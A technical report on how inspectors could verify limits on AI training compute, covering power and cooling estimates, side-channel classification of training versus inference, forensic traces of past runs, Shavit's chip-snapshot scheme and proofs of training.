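Inspectors can estimate how much power a hall uses from the heat its cooling water carries away. They can measure the flow with an ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside of the pipe, and the temperature rise with two sensors. Servers drawing 16 megawatts need about 380 kilograms of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees. At that rise, an error of half a degree changes the result by 5 percent, and heat that escapes through the air adds to the error. If the water carries away much more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the hall has an undeclared supply.

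Cooling measurements cannot track a calculation second by second, because the water and metal take minutes to warm up. They also reveal little about the owner's business beyond the size of the load.

Inspectors should record the hall's maximum power capacity as well as its current draw. An idle accelerator uses much less power than a busy one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle NVIDIA A100, a GPU from 2020 that draws about 370 watts at full load. An inspector who estimated the number of A100s from their power draw, and mistook idle ones for busy ones, would count only about a sixth to a quarter of them. The ratings of the transformers, switchgear and chillers indicate the hall's capacity even when the operator has paused the machines.

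### From a hall's power to a limit on computation

In this example, a hall draws 20 megawatts with every machine running flat out. A fifth of this goes to cooling and power conversion, so 16 megawatts reaches the servers. Inspectors assume that all the accelerators are NVIDIA B200s. By the manufacturer's figures, a server with eight of them draws about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. A share of the network switches and storage brings this to about 2 kilowatts. The number of accelerators is then

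16,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 8,000.

Each can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit number format, the kind developers commonly use for training. Thirty days contain 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds, so the most the hall could do is

8,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is nearly five times the European threshold for a single model. The hall's speed, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, is less than a fifth of the speed at which the former US executive order required a report on a cluster.

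The answer changes considerably if the hall holds older chips. The table uses the same 16 megawatts and the manufacturer's rounded figures for each GPU.

| Accelerators in the hall | Power for each | Number | Most operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.0 kW | 8,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| H200 | 1.4 kW | 11,400 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| A100 | 0.9 kW | 17,800 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the power to B200s, half to A100s | 2.0 and 0.9 kW | 12,900 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

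An inspector who knows only the power draw could be wrong by a factor of more than two about the number of accelerators and more than three about the computation. Opening a few randomly chosen racks would reduce this error far more than buying a better meter. Assuming the most efficient chip available gives the safest upper limit on computation but also the lowest estimate of the number of accelerators.

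The limit is less firm for two further reasons. First, an accelerator can do more operations a second in a coarser number format. The A100's advertised speed doubles from 312 to 624 trillion operations a second when the operator switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Second, operators can run chips at a lower voltage. Each operation is then slower but uses less energy, so a hall with spare accelerators could get more computation from the same power supply. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the usual voltage range. In the other direction, real work never reaches the advertised speed. Even with simple matrix multiplications in 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues got only 247 trillion operations a second from the A100.

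### Why power does not show how much computing took place

The calculation above puts an upper limit on how much computing the hall could have done. A power meter records only the total energy used, so to estimate how much computing the hall actually did, inspectors would also need to know the energy used per operation. This varies widely. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values being multiplied.

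They worked out how much undeclared computation a perfect meter could miss. An operator declares work that takes up a share *h* of the machine's capacity. The verifier knows its number format but not its exact energy cost, so has to accept any total that the most expensive version of the declared work could explain. The most that could go unnoticed, as a multiple of the machine's capacity in the declared format, is the smaller of

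*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *c* + *b*  and  (1 − *h*) × *g*.

The first expression is the limit set by energy, where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden one, and *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power. The second is the limit set by time, where *g* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. With measured values of *r*₁ = 2.19, *r*₀ = 1.10 and *c* = 0.51 trillionths of a joule, and with *b* = 0.26 and *g* = 2, both expressions equal 1.16 when *h* is 0.42. In the worst case, the meter therefore cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine could do in its declared format at full capacity.

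This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible on a real machine. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used. If the same share held for the hall of B200s, which nobody has tested, an operator could hide 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations from an energy meter in 30 days.

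Verifiers could reduce the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware and measuring its energy use. To do this, they would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which they have no trusted way to observe yet. With strong assumptions about what kind of work an operator would want to hide, the figure falls to 0.059. A team on a short visit would not have the rerun results or any grounds for those assumptions.

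### Network links between machines

Accelerators that train a model together have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second and about 27 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit a second. Real systems divide this traffic among many links and overlap it with other work, but they still need fast links. Inference can run on much slower links. At four bytes per token, a link of 1 gigabit a second could carry about 31 million tokens a second.

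Inspectors can follow cables, count switch ports and read model numbers, which requires a cable plan and several hours but no special instruments. Finding only slow links between small groups of machines would be good evidence that the hall could not train a very large model efficiently that day, but an operator could unplug cables before the visit and reconnect them afterwards. Fast links are weak evidence of training, because owners also use them to run large models across several machines.

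Scher and Thiergart therefore propose limiting the links permanently. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves, but their connection to the outside would be just fast enough to send text and too slow to share training results. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. They also warn that developers are getting better at training across separate groups of chips, which would weaken such a limit.

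Inspectors would learn more by measuring the traffic between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests identifying the largest training runs by the number of accelerators, their steady high use and the pattern of communication between them, which network switches could record. Traffic volumes alone reveal the general design of the system. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would copy the data itself, which could include the model. Both sides would therefore have to vet the device and agree on how to analyse its recordings confidentially, which would take longer than a short visit allows.

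### Telling training from inference

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that a training step runs data forward through the model, works backward to calculate corrections and then updates the parameters, while inference only runs data forward. The GPU's power draw dips briefly during the update because that stage depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so the power draw of the whole hall should rise and fall about once a second.

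Researchers have tried to recognise these patterns with three kinds of sensor. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that GPUs report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up changes in current, around a GPU's supply cables. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) used a similar coil to record the work an operator had declared, then looked for anything that differed from it, so his software needed no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data center.

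| Study | Design and hardware | Result on ordinary work | Result on altered work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings once a second; 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on one H200; 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks | 97% accuracy on language models absent from the classifier's examples | At least 99% detection for three kinds of disguise, 48–88% for a fourth |
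| Kimpson | Coil on one H200; 23.4 hours with one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of recordings of disguised training detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter on a data center's supply | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations |

In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Adding a rule based on the power dip raised detection of the hardest kind to detect to at least 98 percent. In small-scale training, the strongest disguise from the simulation required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

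It is harder to judge how well classifiers perform on unfamiliar equipment and work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, trained on one kind of data-center GPU, was right more than 90 percent of the time on another, but it did much worse when moved between consumer and data-center GPUs. Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings. The version they had strengthened against disguises caught all three of his runs with training hidden alongside inference, but it also labelled every recording of a GPU reading users' prompts as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4 percent of those recordings but missed one of the hidden runs completely. An inspector who brought either classifier to a new site could not know whether to expect false alarms or missed training.

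Even a small error rate can produce many false reports in a large hall. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of other work as training. If inspectors applied it once to each of 8,000 GPUs in a hall doing no training, they would expect about 245 false reports. Repeating the measurements would eliminate many of these, but the classifier might flag a GPU doing an unusual kind of legitimate work every time.

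The sensors also need different kinds of access. A GPU's own readings pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors could trust them only with tamper-resistant hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues say does not yet exist. Inspectors can use their own coil, but somebody has to open the server to fit it. A meter on the main supply is much less intrusive and covers the whole hall. In the simulation, the meter worked if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

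The main weakness of the supply meter is the lack of real data. Kimpson and colleagues had no power records from a large training run, because companies keep them private. Their model of training uses published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power records. Ansari reports that other researchers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy using data from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster where nobody was trying to hide anything. None of these experiments tested an inspector's own meter at a working AI data center whose operator was trying to hide its activity.

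According to the simulation study, a regular rise and fall in power can also come from repeated non-AI calculations, some kinds of batch inference or the GPUs' power controllers. Batteries that smooth the supply could hide the pattern, and an owner may have installed them to protect the grid. Inspectors should ask where any such batteries are and measure power between them and the accelerators.

### Where researchers disagree

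Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that anyone could reliably classify computing work from power and similar measurements if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive them. They thought temporary access to the code might make it feasible by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples from the site. In April 2026 Ansari rated classification as deployable with a cooperative operator and achievable in the near term with a hostile one, but knew of no study measuring how often power monitoring gives false alarms.

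The later experiments provide such figures and make the doubters' position harder to defend for a single GPU, but they have not settled the matter for a hostile state. Kimpson tested disguises that did not adapt to his detector, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent who can run any code to produce misleading signals. Kimpson, Baker and Graham call power a weak limit on hidden computation in one paper and a modest meter sufficient to detect training in another. These claims are compatible because the first is about how much computing took place and the second is about what kind.

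Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including power sensors, network taps and whistleblower programmes. But they expect operators to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart put more faith in physical access, which they say can often substitute for missing technology.

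### Visits compared with permanent instruments

A short visit works well for counting chips but poorly for learning how they are used, because two hours is less than 0.3 percent of a 30-day month. With a day's notice, an operator can save the progress of a training run and switch the chips to inference before inspectors arrive.

Unannounced visits would do better, since large training runs last for weeks. The hall of B200s would need 64 days at top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. If it trained on half of all days, chosen without regard to the visits, five surprise visits would have a 97 percent chance of falling on at least one training day. But this works only if inspectors can start measuring before the operator can react, and guards at the gate can easily delay them long enough for the operator to pause a run.

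Longer observation also overcomes some disguises. Of the runs in the simulation that used the strongest disguise, measurements exposed 44 percent in the first hour, 75 percent in six hours and 87 percent in a day. The meter raised a false alarm on about one day in a thousand.

Kimpson's method needs repeated access for another reason. When he used about four minutes of one day's declared inference as the standard for comparison, the monitor wrongly flagged an average of 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. Inspectors who recorded a standard during one visit would therefore get many false alarms later. They would also have to make sure the operator ran only declared work during the recording, because otherwise the monitor could learn to accept hidden training as normal. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training,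 since a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause, so an alarm would not prove a violation. A permanent instrument lets inspectors investigate while the records are recent, and they can still count accelerators and check seals on occasional visits.

The case for permanent instruments is strongest when the limit is on total computation. To show that a hall stayed below a threshold, the operator has to account for the hall's capacity over the whole period. If reliable records cover 95 percent of the month in the B200 example, the hall could have performed at most 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the remaining 5 percent. With one visit and no records, nearly all of the month's 4.7 × 10²⁵ possible operations remain unaccounted for. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expect that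 their probe would need continuous monitoring on site.

### Managed access

When a nuclear host covers equipment under managed access, swipe samples may still pick up particles that have drifted outside the cover. If a data center owner screens a rack, its serial numbers and cables leave no such trace outside the screen. Inspectors then cannot count the accelerators or see how they are connected, which may be what they came to establish.

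From outside the screen, inspectors could still measure the electricity entering a rack and the heat leaving it, and use both to estimate the rack's capacity, with the errors shown above for unknown chips. To reduce these errors, the host might let inspectors choose a few screened racks at random and see only the serial numbers and the cables leaving each one. This would protect most of the design, and because the choice is random, the host could not prepare only the racks that inspectors would see.

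Fast power measurements raise a different problem because the recording may contain secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of AI models, and even users' text. Their coil took ten million readings a second, but their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. A host could reasonably insist on the slower rate, or on a sealed device that analyses the signal and reports only whether it matches the declared work. With a sealed device, inspectors would have to trust equipment that the host had also examined, which is easier to arrange for a permanent instrument than for one brought in for a short visit.

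## Whether past AI training leaves evidence an inspector could find

Uranium particles can help inspectors even when they arrive late, because people shed the particles unintentionally, have trouble removing them, and cannot change the isotopes that record how the material was made. No known trace of AI training has all three properties. A run that ended last year may have left files, logs, electricity records and a finished model. The operator can erase or edit most of these, and the records it cannot alter show how much power or hardware it had but rarely what it did with them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having AI chips record part of their own work, but this helps only if the recording starts before the forbidden run.

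### The five conditions applied to a finished run

A forbidden training run at a data center leaves traces, because the machines save copies of the model, write logs and draw megawatts of power. If inspectors arrive six months after the run ended, whether the traces survive depends largely on the operator, who has had time to delete them. Inspectors may have to find the right drive among thousands, or one that has since left the country. Detection fails if the operator has encrypted the files and withholds the key. Even a readable copy of a forbidden model does not show that it was trained at that data center.

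| Trace | How long it lasts | Who controls it | How hard it is to erase or alter | Does it separate forbidden from permitted work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data in chip memory | Until the next job or loss of power | Operator | Trivial | Yes, but only for the current job |
| Files on drives | Until somebody overwrites or destroys them | Operator | Easy, especially with encryption | Yes, if complete and readable |
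| Logs on site | Days to years, depending on settings | Operator | Easy to delete, harder to fake consistently | Often, if genuine |
| Cloud billing records | Usually years | Cloud company | Hard without the company's help | Seldom |
| Electricity records | Usually years | Power company | Hard if the company is independent | No |
| Cooling records | Depends on settings | Operator | Easy | No |
| Wear on chips and drives | Life of the part | Operator | Replace the part | No |
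| Trained model | As long as any copy exists | Anyone with a copy | Easy to delete on site, hard to recall once copied | Partly |

### Memory, drives and wear

During training, each accelerator holds part of the model in its memory. The contents fade within seconds or minutes once the power goes off, and the next job overwrites them.

Drives keep data for much longer. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state, so they can restart after a crash. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes. Forensic examiners routinely recover ordinary deleted files from old disks, but solid-state drives clear deleted blocks in the background, and many data center drives encrypt everything they store. Destroying the encryption key makes the whole drive unreadable within seconds, and there is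 no similarly quick way to remove all traces from a contaminated floor.

An operator in a hurry may still overlook a backup or an engineer's laptop. Inspectors on a short visit would need luck to find either one, because copying a single 15-terabyte drive at one gigabyte a second takes more than four hours.

Hardware wear resembles uranium contamination in that it builds up whether or not anyone wants it to. Drives count the data written to them and the hours they have been on, but these counts are weak evidence of past training. Saving a 1.4-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 30 days writes about 1,000 terabytes, or 10 terabytes on each of 100 drives. Manufacturers build many data center drives to withstand a full rewrite every day for five years, so a 15-terabyte drive could take that much in one day of ordinary use. Chips age with heat and voltage, but a year of inference ages them too.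 Inspectors might use wear to challenge a claim that a hall had stood idle, but they would first need tests on hardware with a known history.

### Logs and electricity records

A data center's scheduling software normally records who ran which program, on which machines and for how long. Monitoring software may also record each accelerator's power draw and temperature. Genuine logs of this kind could identify a large training run quite well, but an administrator can delete or edit them. Forging them convincingly is harder, because records from the scheduler, storage system and network should all match each other and the electricity bill. For example, logs that show an idle hall in a week when the bill shows 20 megawatts would need an explanation.

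If the developer rented its machines, the cloud company also has records. According to Ansari, who rates this source as usable today, cloud companies already log the type and number of accelerators, the hours used, the network layout and the power draw. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the bill would be very noticeable. But a customer can split the work among several cloud companies, and a developer that uses its own data center has no cloud bill.

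Electricity records last a long time but contain little detail. An inspector needs at least two power readings a second to recognise the rhythm of training, whereas a power company usually bills from averages over 15 minutes or more. A small training run can also go unnoticed in the total. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than 1 percent of the load of a 20-megawatt hall.

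Old electricity bills are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one took place. The 20-megawatt hall of B200s in the earlier example could perform at most 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the bill shows that the hall drew only 2 megawatts, the limit falls to about 4.7 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. The inspector still has to rule out a private generator and make the same assumptions about chips and number formats. Cooling records can confirm the load, but the operator usually keeps them.

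### The trained model

The finished model is likely to outlast other evidence of training, because its owner wants to keep it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fits on a pocket drive. Shavit points out that people can copy a model undetectably once it exists, so an operator can clean out the data center and keep the model elsewhere. For the same reason, finding a forbidden model on a drive in the data center would not prove that it was trained there. It may have come from another site, just as the highly enriched particles at Natanz had come from outside the plant.

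Inspectors who obtain a model can roughly estimate the computation behind it. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text used in training. Inspectors can count the parameters, but the file need not record the tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens would mean 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and 20 trillion would mean 1.2 × 10²⁵, on either side of the European threshold. The model's performance is some guide to which is closer. However, Ansari notes that developers can transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, so a capable model may have needed little training of its own.

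A model also retains traces of its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested whether particular items were in that data by using models' tendency to overfit temporarily to data they were just trained on. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write that language models retain the rough order of their training data.

These imprints are the closest thing in a data center to an isotopic signature, since developers leave them unintentionally. But inspectors need to know which data to test for, and the imprints do not show where or when the training happened. Liu and Sharma also found that this kind of statistical test could not reliably detect undeclared data that a developer added to a declared set.

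### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit, then at Harvard University, wanted to give inspectors a trace that the operator could not secretly remove. Under his proposal, firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would pause each chip at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage. It would also store a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the copy, where the operator could not change it. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in an innocent model just before each snapshot.

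The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The developer must be able to produce a transcript that leads to each snapshot.

Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, at the data center or at a neutral site. If they can't match a hash to a transcript, that is evidence of an undeclared run.

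Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computation as the original. Inspectors would instead choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and rerun only the training between them. The result should be close to the later checkpoint but will not match it exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The rerun would happen on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would see hashes and results, but not the developer's data or model.

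A snapshot would be better evidence than a uranium particle in one respect, because it would tie a particular model to a particular chip. A particle may have been carried into the site on someone's shoe.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns *C* chips, each capable of *a* operations a day, and needs *H* operations over *T* days for the forbidden part of a training run. Even if the chips run at full speed, the developer must use at least *H* ÷ (*aT*) of them, so a chip chosen at random took part with probability at least *H* ÷ (*aTC*).

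The chip must also hold a snapshot. If the firmware takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance of at least one in a monitoring period of *m* days is 1 − exp(−*fm*). With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, this is 95 percent. The chance that one inspection exposes the run is therefore

*q* = *H* ÷ (*aTC*) × (1 − exp(−*fm*)).

By the same reasoning as with swipes, detecting the run with probability *p* takes

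*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

inspections, spread evenly over the *T* days.

For example, if *H* is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the forbidden part takes 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips running for a year. These are 4 percent of the developer's chips, so *q* is 3.8 percent, and the inspector needs about 60 inspections a year, or five a month, for a 90 percent chance of detection. The table gives Shavit's results for this and other cases.

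| Operations in the forbidden part | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year if the developer owns 1,000 | If it owns 100,000 | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips | Too few chips | 58 |

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. If the developer in the example finished in 30 days on 49,000 chips, five inspections that month would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

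A snapshot from before the run passes the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore sets *H* equal to the limit and promises detection only for runs of at least twice that size. Catching smaller violations requires more inspections.

He also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide inspectorate would need. Catching training runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would require about 1,160. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ operations would reduce that to about 116.

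### What the scheme assumes

The formula holds only if inspectors can sample from all the chips the developer might use. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, because firmware cannot yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. But if 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips are exempt, the developer can do the example's whole forbidden run on those, and inspectors will find nothing on the other 95,000. Older chips create a similar gap, because by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features.

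The chips must also refuse any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Shavit expects that a well-equipped opponent with unlimited physical access could defeat this protection, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. That would not help if the manufacturer had secretly agreed to build in a way to switch off the recording.

Checking the transcripts is probably the hardest part. The developer knows the true record and may be willing to use more computation to fake a record than it used for the run. It could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would counter this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate. The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before it knows what the snapshots will contain. Committing to the data beforehand is difficult in reinforcement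 learning, where the model's own attempts at a task produce the training data.

Shavit described his paper as a high-level design with open problems. In April 2026, Ansari still listed proof of training among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### Proofs of training up to 2026

Researchers have since built and tested several of the missing parts, mostly on small models or for less adversarial settings than an arms inspection. Much of this work makes partial reruns more reliable or reduces the resources they need. *PoTS* (2025) describes a way to check individual training steps using up to 70 percent fewer resources than methods that retrain all of a model's parameters.

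*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the rounding differences between machines by measuring how far honest reruns on different GPUs drift apart and treating any larger difference as a sign of cheating. No attack in their tests succeeded, and checking added 14.3 percent to the computation. An attack designed to stay within the permitted differences got past each of three earlier methods, including Choi and colleagues', in at least one setting. But Su and colleagues assume that a customer specifies the training in advance and that the contractor keeps the evidence, and a government hiding a run would do neither.

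Liu and Sharma's software creates a signed record during training. It stores fingerprints of the model and data at every update and reruns about 1 percent of the updates as a check. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19 percent. If each undeclared update has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a check, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent for ten updates and 95 percent for 300. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a protected program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a state with skilled hackers.

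Cryptographers have tried to avoid reruns with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Proving training is substantially harder than proving inference, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Liang and colleagues call a full proof prohibitively expensive for language models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang appear to disagree, judging by the title of their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

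Other methods prove less than a full training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that changes a small share of the parameters. Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An inspector could use this method to confirm that a declared model scores below some limit on dangerous tasks, but the developer chooses which model to present.

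Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only training that the developer has declared. Inspectors still need something like Shavit's random chip inspections to rule out a hidden run.

### Undeclared sites and outside records

A state with a secret data center will not keep transcripts there for inspectors. Shavit acknowledges that his framework needs the developer's continuous participation and consent. The history of nuclear inspections makes this dependence a serious objection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that safeguards built around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Swipe sampling helped fill that gap because uranium sheds particles whether or not its owner cooperates.

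The objection is somewhat weaker if recording starts at the chip factory. A chip with compulsory firmware would keep taking snapshots wherever its owner moved it, and moving it would leave a gap at the declared site. If the developer in the example shipped 4,030 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret hall, and inspectors asked to see 73 registered chips chosen at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one was missing. Inspectors would then have good reason to ask what the missing chip was doing, though the check itself would not tell them. The check would also miss chips that were never registered.

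For those chips, inspectors would depend on records that other people hold. A secret hall drawing 20 megawatts uses 14,400 megawatt-hours a month, and an independent power company would know about it. Such data is useful to a government checking on a private company, but foreign inspectors checking on a government can rely on it much less, because the state may own the power company or build a generator on the site. Ansari adds that infrared images from above can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. Archived images could show when a hall was running, but not what it was computing.

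Chip sales are harder for a state to hide because the seller's records are often in another country. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 could make chips at the scale used for efficient AI training. Ansari reports that a researcher has already used ordinary customs data to trace chip shipments through countries that help buyers evade export controls. Inspectors could use such records to find that several thousand undeclared accelerators had reached a country. This would justify a search, but the chips could be for a weather office rather than a forbidden training run.

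Outside records therefore only partly answer the objection. They make it harder to hide that a large data center exists, but inspectors would still need the operator's files, the model itself or a witness to establish that the center trained a forbidden model.

A witness can describe a training run, and explain what it was for, long after the operator has wiped the drives. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18 percent, and fear of punishment could lower it further.
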